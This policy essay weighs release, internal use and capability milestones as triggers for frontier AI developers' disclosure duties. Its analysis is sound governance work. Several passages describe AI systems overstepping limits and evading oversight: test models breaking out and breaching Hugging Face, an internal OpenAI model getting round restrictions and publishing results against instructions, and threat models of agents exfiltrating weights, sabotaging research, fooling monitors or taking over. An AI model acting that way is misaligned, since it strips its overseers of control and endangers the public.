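Companies change models after launch, sometimes without announcing it. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. Transformer points out that OpenAI's tests missed the problem and that outside experts might have spotted it. Anthropic's proposed framework would probably not have required a new card for this update, because flattery is hardly a substantial new capability. The accompanying post, however, says that a company should update the card if it substantially revises the model, which could include a change in behaviour. The difference in wording matters because an update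 can make a model less safe without making it more capable.

When a company does document a modified model, it may rely on earlier assessments. OpenAI's card for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for coding, refers readers to the original GPT-5 card for much of the risk assessment. OpenAI reported that the modified model was better at cybersecurity than its predecessors but still below the High level. Reusing earlier assessments saves work, but readers have to trust the company's judgement that the older results still apply.

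Small updates can also add up. Suppose a rule requires a new card only if an update raises a model's time horizon by at least 20% over the previous version. Ten updates of 10% each would multiply the time horizon by about 2.6 (1.1^10) without requiring a card. Comparing each update with the last version that had a card would close this loophole, since the second update would bring the total increase to 21% and require a new card.

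#### Models "not at the frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI's reasoning was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. The safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have considered it unsafe to release. Without a new report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

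The explanation may have been consistent with the White House pledge, which covers models more powerful than the state of the art. But that definition is relative to the best model, so a company allowed to compare a product with its own unreleased models could describe everything it sells as behind the frontier. This flaw grows as the gap between internal and public models widens. A fixed threshold of ability or computing power would avoid the problem, though legislators would have to revise it as ordinary models improved.

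#### Missing cards

Companies sometimes don't publish on time. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after release in early 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card that July, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. On 9 July 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5, again without a card, according to a trade-press report, Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. That report covers the launch, so a card may have followed. These cases show a weakness of voluntary promises more than of release as a trigger, because the launch dates made the missing cards easy to notice.

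### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that tying new disclosure requirements to model releases is convenient but has large downsides.

Greenblatt first argues that new requirements attached to launch will tend to be met badly. AI companies are often in a great hurry to deploy models, and deployment is already complicated. If a document must be ready before release, staff will be under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers will also use their time inefficiently because they have to do the work in a short period.

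The cases above only partly support this objection. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was thin even though it came three weeks after the launch, so a fixed deadline was not the reason. A company can also start writing early. Anthropic had its long card for Mythos Preview ready on the day of the announcement, although it had no general launch to hurry towards. The objection is strongest for work that can't start until the final version of the model exists, and for anything added late to the list. Greenblatt himself says that tying requirements to releases may not be a mistake if another process proves too hard to establish.

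Greenblatt's next objection is that most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal deployment, at least until AI has large economic effects or there is an obvious AI-enabled military build-up. By launch, the company has very probably already been using the model, and someone could have stolen it. A card published just before external release therefore arrives after much of the risk has begun.

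The claim about timing is well supported, since Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before outsiders heard about it. The claim that internal risks are larger is harder to settle. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon usually needs access to a model, which release provides. But an unreleased model can also harm outsiders. According to CBS News, two OpenAI models being tested in July 2026 broke out of their isolated environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence against relying on release as the trigger, but it is weaker evidence for an internal-use trigger, because the models were being tested and OpenAI may not yet have put them to work.

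Greenblatt also worries that tying duties to external deployment implies that this is where the risks are, and that a company's other activities are safe as long as it doesn't release the model. Even people who know better may start to act as if this were true, because their procedures direct their attention to launches. He offers no evidence for this effect, and OpenAI's conduct is partial evidence against it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal deployment and again before external deployment. So a company can publish at launch and still take earlier stages seriously. Legislators and journalists, who mostly see launches, may be easier to mislead.

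Finally, a release trigger makes it awkward to ask for information about models that never leave the company. Greenblatt thinks this matters most if internal models are very capable in absolute terms and also far ahead of public ones, for example by more than a year at the 2025 rate of progress. Known delays before release have been much shorter than a year, though they exclude models that companies never release. Greenblatt would prefer regular reports, or a deadline some time after release.

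### The argument that release duties widen the gap

Greenblatt objects that release duties come too late. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that these duties could also do harm by delaying release. In mid-2026 it tentatively recommended on its AI Futures Notes blog that nobody delay public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment.

The argument starts from a simplified cycle. A company uses a model internally to help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor is able to take over and has goals that lead it to try, it does so after release. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to build the next model, and the cycle repeats. Checks at release may come too late, even though the catastrophe happens afterward, because the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals.

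The post gives several reasons to doubt that a company could simply refuse to release a dangerous model. The model might appear safe in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would push the company to launch such a useful model. The model might also escape, or someone might steal its weights and deploy it. It is therefore better to intervene before internal use, which a check at launch does little to address.

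Delaying release also has drawbacks. The larger the gap between internal and public models, the less the public and governments understand what AI can do, and the more power the few people with access to the best models hold. Outsiders also go without tools that might help with safety research or coordination. The post argues that the EU's AI Act, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and proposals to make developers liable for harm could widen this gap. The author thinks these measures may do more harm than good, but is "far from confident".

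One of the two main counter-arguments the post considers is that wider access makes catastrophic misuse easier. The author thinks this risk is quite low for models at the level of Mythos Preview, but that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. The effect of a delay over the following one to five years is less clear, because gradual release also teaches society about the risks and equips more defenders. The balance between attack and defence may be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, but developers can more easily block dangerous biology requests without hampering defenders.

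The other counter-argument is that release speeds up AI research elsewhere, which the author calls "plausibly the biggest downside". Rivals can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its outputs, so powerful AI arrives sooner and the leading company has less time to spare for safety. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this. Developers might reduce the problem by blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

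Much of the argument depends on how likely a takeover by misaligned AI is. A reader who thinks human misuse is the larger danger will see more value in delaying release, at least in the short term. The post also acknowledges that delaying release could be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

The post suggests that companies should publicly release models close to automating AI research before using them for research internally. A company that did this would have to publish the model's card before that internal research began, which would remove much of Greenblatt's objection about timing. No developer in the dated cases above has followed this order.

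### Does a duty to publish delay release?

The argument about the gap applies to a disclosure rule only if the rule delays launches. Testing and safeguards clearly can delay them. In November 2026 OpenAI said that its new requirements for safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and for evidence of aligned behaviour "slow the pace of model releases". But OpenAI set those release conditions itself, and publishing the results is a smaller, separate task. The post's examples of actual delay are Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview and the American government's restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, and neither is a publication duty.

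A duty to publish holds up a launch only if the card is the last thing to be finished. Let t be the day testing ends, c the number of days needed to write and approve the card afterwards, and p the day everything else is ready. Then:

delay caused by the card = t + c − p, or zero if that is negative

Suppose that everything else for Model M is ready on day 120 and that the card takes 15 days to write after testing ends. If testing ends on day 100, the card is ready on day 115 and doesn't delay the launch. If testing ends on day 118, the card is ready on day 133 and the launch slips by 13 days. The company could avoid that delay by writing the card in two days, which is the rushed work that Greenblatt predicts. Each day the company saves by rushing shortens the delay by a day, so critics can't count both the full delay and the full effect of rushing against the same launch.

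Requiring a model card at release would cause a delay that is small next to the existing gap between internal and public models. Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days after launch. If a binding rule had delayed the launch by 22 days, and time horizons were doubling every four months, the ratio between internal and public time horizons would have increased by about 13%. Under the same assumption, the wait between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 increased it by about 80%. A binding rule might also have led Google to finish the card sooner.

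Drafters can reduce the delay further by allowing a company to launch first and publish shortly afterwards. Anthropic's proposed 30-day right to cure might have this effect. If it applied to a missing card and the period ran from the launch, Google's 22-day lapse would have gone unpunished. The outline does not specify when the period starts.

Legal exposure is a more plausible cause of long delays than the work of writing the card. A published card lets critics and regulators compare a company's conduct with its promises, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that expects a challenge may postpone the launch until it can defend the card. If it uses the delay to fix a real problem, disclosure has served part of its purpose. But if only release triggers disclosure, the company can also avoid the challenge by continuing to use the model internally without publishing a card.

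## Internal use as the trigger

An internal-use trigger stops a company from avoiding disclosure by never releasing a model. It would also have made the first disclosure about Mythos Preview six weeks earlier. Whether earlier disclosure is worth the burden depends on how much harm an unreleased model can do and whether disclosure makes that harm less likely.

### Dangers before release

In January 2025 METR published *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment*, a post in which Lawrence Chan argued that frontier safety policies put too much weight on tests before launch. Manufacturers test cars and toys before selling them because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them. A company can endanger the wider public just by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. Governments require researchers who study dangerous pathogens to take strong security measures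 early, and METR wanted the same for developers of models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

METR describes three dangers. Someone could steal the model's weights and use them to do harm. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could pursue goals that nobody intended. Such an agent might sabotage further research, copy its own weights out of the company or recruit human supporters, and some of this could happen during its training.

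METR's post mentions automated AI research only in passing, but later papers treat it as a separate danger. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies use internal models to build the next generation, so decisions that no outsider can examine affect what the public gets later and how soon. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could automate its own research and, unnoticed, accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

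In August 2026, after its models had breached Hugging Face, OpenAI accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### Which of these dangers disclosure could reduce

Disclosure does least to address the theft of model weights. Weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them, so a duty that starts with internal use comes after the risk has begun. Maheshwari and colleagues, who wrote the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide to reporting on internal use, think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. Announcing a model could attract thieves, and METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection. Private disclosure to a government might help more, because governments can offer protection, such as the data centre guards and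 threat assessment teams that Stix and colleagues suggest.

Regulators can better judge the risk of insider misuse if they know how many people can use the model, which safeguards apply to them and whether anyone checks the logs. A regulator who knew that hundreds of employees had access to a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, could ask why. But a full description of the controls would also help an employee trying to get round them, so Maheshwari and colleagues would put this material in a confidential annex.

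Outside experts can also find weaknesses in how a company supervises its agents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and colleagues) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He needed access to the system, which no published report provides. But a report on what the agents may do, and who or what monitors them, would at least show experts and regulators where to look.

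The case for disclosure is strongest for AI research automation, because part of the harm is that governments and the public get no warning. If developers regularly published figures on how much of their research AI does, governments and the public would see when progress was about to speed up. But rivals would see the same figures. Charnock and colleagues warn that news that a company is moving computing power towards internal use could push competitors to do the same, and Stix and colleagues would give the public only high-level information for a similar reason.

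A company that develops a dangerous model in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent. METR also thinks these people deserve to know what the company is doing about the risk, even if telling them prevents none of these harms. Knowing what models can do also helps people prepare. If they know that an image generator can produce convincing photographs of events that never happened, they can be more sceptical of the pictures they see.

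### What counts as internal use

A legal duty triggered by internal use must define the term, and researchers define it differently. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words but add that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development. Charnock and colleagues deliberately drop the word "exclusively" and count any model, public or not, that does privileged tasks. These materially shape the company's research, development or infrastructure, and include AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining core systems.

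The two approaches give different answers in hard cases.

| Case | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint that staff use for one day | Counts, however brief the use | Counts if it did a privileged task |
| An agent that does only AI research | Counts if outsiders have no access | Counts |
| A model that labels training data | Counts only if unreleased | Counts, even if it is also on sale |
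| A model shared with contractors | Unclear | Counts if it does privileged tasks |
| A model under continuous retraining | Counts, with no clear date for a new disclosure | Counts, with the same problem |

Short-lived checkpoints are common. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the company put several snapshots into "provisional internal use" late in training, and a growing number of staff used them. Under either definition, a strict rule could require a separate disclosure for each snapshot. Exempting brief use would cut the paperwork, but an agent with access to company systems can do a lot of damage in a day. Maheshwari and colleagues would instead let a company report only on the riskiest of several similar models and explain why its argument covers the others.

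When an agent is used only for research, it is hard to tell use from development. A company might claim that an agent testing new training methods is an experiment. Charnock and colleagues rule this out by listing AI research as a privileged task, and a regulator could get a similar result by asking whether the company relies on the agent's output. Under that test, an agent is in use if its code goes into the next model's training run, but a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave so that they could study it is not.

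The exclusive definition misses a model that labels training data if the public can also buy that model. If such a model had bad goals, it could corrupt the data used to train its successors. The privileged-task definition would cover it, but would also cover an old, weak model sorting documents, and a large developer may have many of those. That definition needs a minimum level of capability or risk to keep the reports readable.

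Defining internal use as exclusive creates a loophole when contractors have access to a model. Pistillo collects several versions of this definition. Meta's covers models available only to its own personnel, while one from Acharya and Delaney allows for a few external experts. On the strictest reading, a developer that gave one outside firm access to Model M on day 0 could say the model was never exclusively internal. If "release" meant general availability, the developer would then owe no disclosure until day 120.

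Neither definition solves the problem of continuous retraining, in which small changes add up as they do in released products. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. One system can also split into several variants that develop separately. More broadly, they argue that an internal model may move gradually from experiment to everyday reliance, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. A definition of internal use can therefore trigger the first disclosure, but later disclosures have to depend on how far the model has changed since the last report.

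Maheshwari and colleagues take a middle position. They count unreleased models and public models that the company runs with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters. This seems the best fit for a disclosure trigger, because a public model should already have a system card, but outsiders lack an account of what is different inside the company. A public model that writes the company's training code would probably count as having expanded access, though the guide doesn't discuss that case.

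### What the company would disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions in four categories. Here are two from each.

| Category | Example questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are the internal models related to the public ones, for example as fine-tuned or distilled variants? In areas such as hacking, how do their abilities differ from those of public models? |
| Usage | What kinds of task do the models do? Do they typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? |
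| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and other controls are in place? Has the company tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? |

If a developer discloses that an internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can infer a good deal about the safety training it received. Disclosing how long an agent works unsupervised helps them estimate how much damage it could do before anyone noticed.

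A company that finds all fifteen questions too burdensome could begin with four. Charnock and colleagues would ask how internal models' abilities differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond. They would also ask what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. That share is the most useful answer for tracking AI research automation, because it should fall as the company hands more of the work to AI. But a company can review every change so quickly that the review is worthless, so Charnock and colleagues also ask how the reviews are done.

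Such questions could discourage companies from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by METR, note that a company under pressure to publish details of its governance may examine its own practices less closely, to avoid having to report bad findings. Reporting the details privately would reduce the embarrassment but not remove it, because a regulator could still find the practices inadequate.

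Stix and colleagues would require developers to give a system card to the staff who will have access to a model, and to selected government bodies, before using it internally. Including staff is sensible because an engineer who uses a new model for coding may not know that it is also good at hacking, or that earlier versions ignored instructions.

Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company write a risk report whenever it begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that the use is safe. The report should cover two threats, AI systems misbehaving on their own and insiders abusing them. For each, it should assess means (whether the model or employee could do the harm and hide it), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether the company's permissions and monitoring would give them the chance). Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments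 based on a lack of means to fail first, because models keep improving.

The duty to report depends on a short series of tests.

1. The company asks whether the system is riskier than anything it has released. This could be because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misaligned goals harder to rule out.
2. If so, the company asks whether the system undermines the argument in its last report. A company with no earlier report must write one. Otherwise an update is due within 14 days, and its length depends on how much has changed.
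3. If the old argument still holds, the company reports once three months have passed since the last report.

Under these rules, the report on Model M would be due on day 14, which is 31 days before partners get access and 106 days before the public does. For Mythos Preview, the deadline would have been 10 March 2026, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model. The report would go to a regulator, and the company could redact the public summary.

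Comparing internal systems with released models keeps routine changes out of the reports. But a company that releases a risky model raises its own baseline, so it no longer has to report an equally risky internal system under the first test. For a company with no public products, every internal system is in scope. The developer also answers the questions itself. Kwon and Casper criticize existing rules for the same reason, since these let a company treat each small change as immaterial.

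### OpenAI's report on a model it had paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of problems with an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Outsiders already knew of the model because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI, staff had limited, monitored access to the model when they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused its internal use.

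Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it got past restrictions on its test environment and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so the behaviour was hard to catch with controls that checked one action at a time.

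OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

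The post covers safeguards well but gives little information on the other three categories. OpenAI doesn't say how many employees had access, when internal use began or how long the pause lasted. It also doesn't give catch rates for the old and new safeguards. Outsiders learned of the failures only after OpenAI had decided the model was safe enough to use again, so they couldn't question that decision beforehand.

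An internal-use trigger would have produced an earlier document, though perhaps a misleading one. OpenAI could have reported only the results of its existing tests on the first day of use, and those tests had missed the problem. The most valuable information came from using the model. Maheshwari and colleagues address this by also requiring a new safety argument, with the same 14-day deadline, after a significant unforeseen incident. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain the failures at about the time it was redesigning the safeguards.

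### Objections to starting the duty this early

Greenblatt criticises release triggers for coming too late, but he doesn't favour requiring disclosure when internal use begins either, at least until AI progress speeds up sharply. He expects that requirement to worsen the rush to finish documents. Companies want to use a new model as soon as it works, sometimes before training has ended, while serious tests can take weeks. METR's evaluation of Mythos Preview, for example, came after Anthropic's staff had begun using the model. If Anthropic had needed to finish its report first, it would have had to postpone internal use or publish a less thorough one.

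The rule could set the deadline later than the trigger, so that the company sends a short notice on the first day of internal use and the full report two weeks later. This would remove most of the reason to rush. Maheshwari and colleagues also allow companies to reuse recent test results that are still valid. However, the model would be in use for two weeks before anyone outside the company could read the argument for its safety. A rule that delayed internal use would also have some support, since the AI Futures Project would rather see companies delay internal use than public release.

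Greenblatt also thinks the start of internal use will become harder to define as companies train and use models in more complex ways. Kwon and Casper agree that it is hard to define. But a company can create a clear date. Snapshots of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 spread gradually among staff, while the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview gave that model's internal use a definite start. METR already recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. If a law required a review at that point, the start date would be the day the company approved the model for that use. Companies could still delay that date by describing real work as testing, and checking for this would require access to their records.

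Greenblatt's remaining objection is political, because he expects companies to resist disclosing unreleased models, particularly if their rivals don't have to. He thinks they would resist less if the duty covered only models that are well ahead of public ones and have been in internal use for some time. Sending the sensitive parts to a regulator might also help. Charnock and colleagues note, however, that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment published in May 2026. That access was voluntary, so it is weak evidence of how the same companies would respond to a binding duty.

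The underlying disagreement is about how much one model's safety record reveals about the next. Greenblatt accepts that a report written after internal use begins comes too late for that model. He thinks this is tolerable if progress is slow and continuous and if safeguards have a buffer, meaning that they would also work for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months or so. Such a buffer is harder to maintain when models improve faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, safeguards with a six-month buffer have to work for models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If it doubles every four months, those tasks are about 2.8 times as long.

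OpenAI's long-running model is evidence against relying on the buffer. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this poorly predicted how the new model would behave, and OpenAI's tests did not warn of the change. One case doesn't show that such surprises are common, only that they can happen at a leading developer in 2026. Greenblatt's argument implies that reports should come sooner if such surprises become frequent.

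## Capability milestones as the trigger

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do rather than on who is using it, as release and internal-use triggers do, so the duty to disclose can start while researchers are still training or testing the model. Such a trigger would cover the models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026, which were still in testing. Its weakness is that someone has to decide when a model has reached a given ability, and at present the developer decides.

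### The Ball and Kokotajlo proposal

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month they jointly proposed four transparency measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They worried that a company could build a system of world-changing ability almost entirely in secret, known only to its staff and perhaps a few senior officials.

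Under the first measure, a company would tell the public when it first observes that it has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by its own safety plan. It would disclose only that it had reached the capability and could keep the method secret. The federal government's AI Safety Institute could publish the news without naming the company. Another measure would have companies publish safety cases for their internal models, with sensitive parts removed, so that outside scientists could comment. Regulators would not have to approve them. Ball and Kokotajlo thought either a law or a voluntary commitment could put the measures into practice.

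A notice that reports only that a milestone was reached can be very short, which largely avoids Greenblatt's worry about rushed documents. Anonymity is harder to guarantee because few companies train frontier models. If one of them gave notice that its model could now attack well-defended computer systems, observers would have only a few companies to consider, and the next launch would probably reveal which one it was.

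The rule's phrase "first observes" could also refer to several different days. OpenAI's automated tests have preset scores suggesting that a model may have reached a threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts. Suppose Model M passes the preset score on day 8, and the group asks for a deep dive on day 10 and records a crossing on day 20. A company could call any of these days its first observation, and would have reason to choose the last. The model may also have had the ability well before day 8. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools and techniques may bring out more of it later.

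"Novel" could mean new to the world or new to the company. On the first reading, the second company to reach a level would not have to disclose anything, and if notices are anonymous, the public can't tell how many companies have the ability. The second reading is more useful, but each company still gives only one notice per level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still at that level in the summer. This rule would not have required OpenAI to report any of the improvements in between.

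Safety plans define "major" by the harm an ability could do. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to learn about beneficial abilities too, and safety plans aren't designed to measure those. The proofs from OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model would not have triggered a notice, however important they were.

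A rule that relies on the company's own plan is easy to adopt because legislatures don't have to define dangerous abilities. But it also lets each company determine its own duty by how it drafts the plan. When METR compared twelve policies in December 2025, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, so these companies would never have owed a notice. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not AI research automation, which Google DeepMind's covered. One company could therefore have to report a model that another would not.

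### Dangerous capabilities and the Astra notices

The first kind of milestone is a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels in each of three areas, including AI self-improvement, the company's term for AI research automation.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
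| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

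On 7 August 2026 OpenAI issued a notice much like the one Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told Axios first. The notice named the model and the level, quoted the definition of Critical and listed new security measures. It did not include test scores or explain how training had produced the ability.

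The finding also changed what OpenAI did internally. The company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and a significant number of those workloads were still on hold eleven days later. It had already been monitoring training and tests that involved tools, and it extended this to all use of Astra with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

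On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical level. This time it gave evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable it had broadly deployed.

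The first notice came 27 days before the launch, and the second came only two days before. A rule requiring disclosure only once the company was sure would have given the public barely more warning than a system card at release. Outsiders can't tell how the August notice compares with an internal-use trigger, because OpenAI has not said when its staff began using Astra for real work.

OpenAI's framework didn't require either notice, since it commits the company to publishing results only for major deployments. But both notices let outsiders compare the company's conduct with its policy. The 2025 framework advises halting further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls. In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected an update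 before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing an update as forthcoming. Without the notices, critics wouldn't have known until launch that OpenAI's adherence to its policy was open to question.

### AI research automation

The other kind of milestone is a level of AI research automation. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, gives two reasons for concern. Developers could lose control over the speed and direction of progress, and anyone who stole or copied an automated researcher could use it to develop other systems designed to do harm.

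In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that it had reached one such milestone, an "automated research intern". The company used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements, and "under human direction" covers a wide range of arrangements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. The intern is also a research goal that doesn't match any level in the company's safety framework. The High level for self-improvement is based on the model's effect on researchers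 compared with their productivity in 2024, while the intern definition concerns the length of tasks the system can do. A reader who knows that OpenAI has its intern therefore can't tell whether the model has reached High.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The estimate, which Anthropic can update, counts work at a level the company calls AL4, which Claude leads under human supervision.

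Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate the contribution of its own model family or fail to detect how much a person had to correct. The share also depends on how work is counted, because a hundred short tasks and one decision about the next training run could be weighted very differently. Outside raters could check part of this by scoring a random sample of the same work.

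Even an accurate share would not show how much faster research is going. Suppose that Claude does a share s of the work in no time at all and that everything else takes as long as before. Then:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

For a share of 26%, the maximum speedup is about 1.35 times. Doubling the pace, which is part of Anthropic's own threshold for research automation, would require a share of at least 50%. The formula is only a rough guide. Claude may do experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, which raises the share without freeing any staff time. It may also improve training methods in a way that speeds up everything, so progress can exceed the formula's limit.

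METR suggested a measure that depends less on judgement, the ratio of a company's research spending on computing power to its spending on labour. A sharp rise could be an early sign that AI was replacing researchers, but it could also mean the company had bought more chips for larger training runs. Accountants could at least check the figures without deciding who led a piece of work.

The Critical level in OpenAI's framework has two tests that would give very different warning times. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would disclose months after the acceleration began, and by then it might have trained several new generations of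 models.

### Few thresholds and gradual progress

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each area, so a model can improve a great deal without crossing one. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI did not treat a model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026, so a capability trigger tied to its framework would not have required it to give notice of this improvement in 2025.

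Gradual improvement also makes the date of a crossing sensitive to small errors. If an ability doubles every D months and a test misjudges it by a factor of k, the company dates the crossing wrongly by:

error in months = D × log₂(k)

With a doubling time of four months, a 20% error moves the date by about a month, and a twofold error moves it by four months. Mythos Preview was in internal use for only six weeks before its announcement.

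A rule could have more thresholds, set closer together. If companies had to report when AI led 5%, 10% and 25% of their research, Anthropic's figures imply that it would have filed three notices between February and August 2026, provided it measured often enough. One notice might mean little, but three in six months would show that automation was advancing quickly. However, people may learn to ignore a long series of small notices.

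OpenAI has proposed a measure that could supply such steps. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company argued that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold, the safeguards would be judged by how well people can monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI proposed the thresholds as limits on development, but regulators could also use them to decide when a company must disclose.

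With a numerical measure, nobody has to name a dangerous ability in advance. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities he expects to appear at the next levels of perplexity. Safety plans are badly suited to catching unexpected abilities. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on a fixed list of known ones. A notice every time log-perplexity fell by another 0.05 would not depend on that list. Outsiders would learn that a company had reached a new level, but not which abilities had appeared there.

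Perplexity measures only pre-training progress, however, and Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity trigger would therefore have produced few notices in that period. Scores are hard to compare between labs, but this matters less for disclosure than for a limit common to all labs, because a company could compare each model with its own previous one. It would need to rescore the older model whenever it changed the test.

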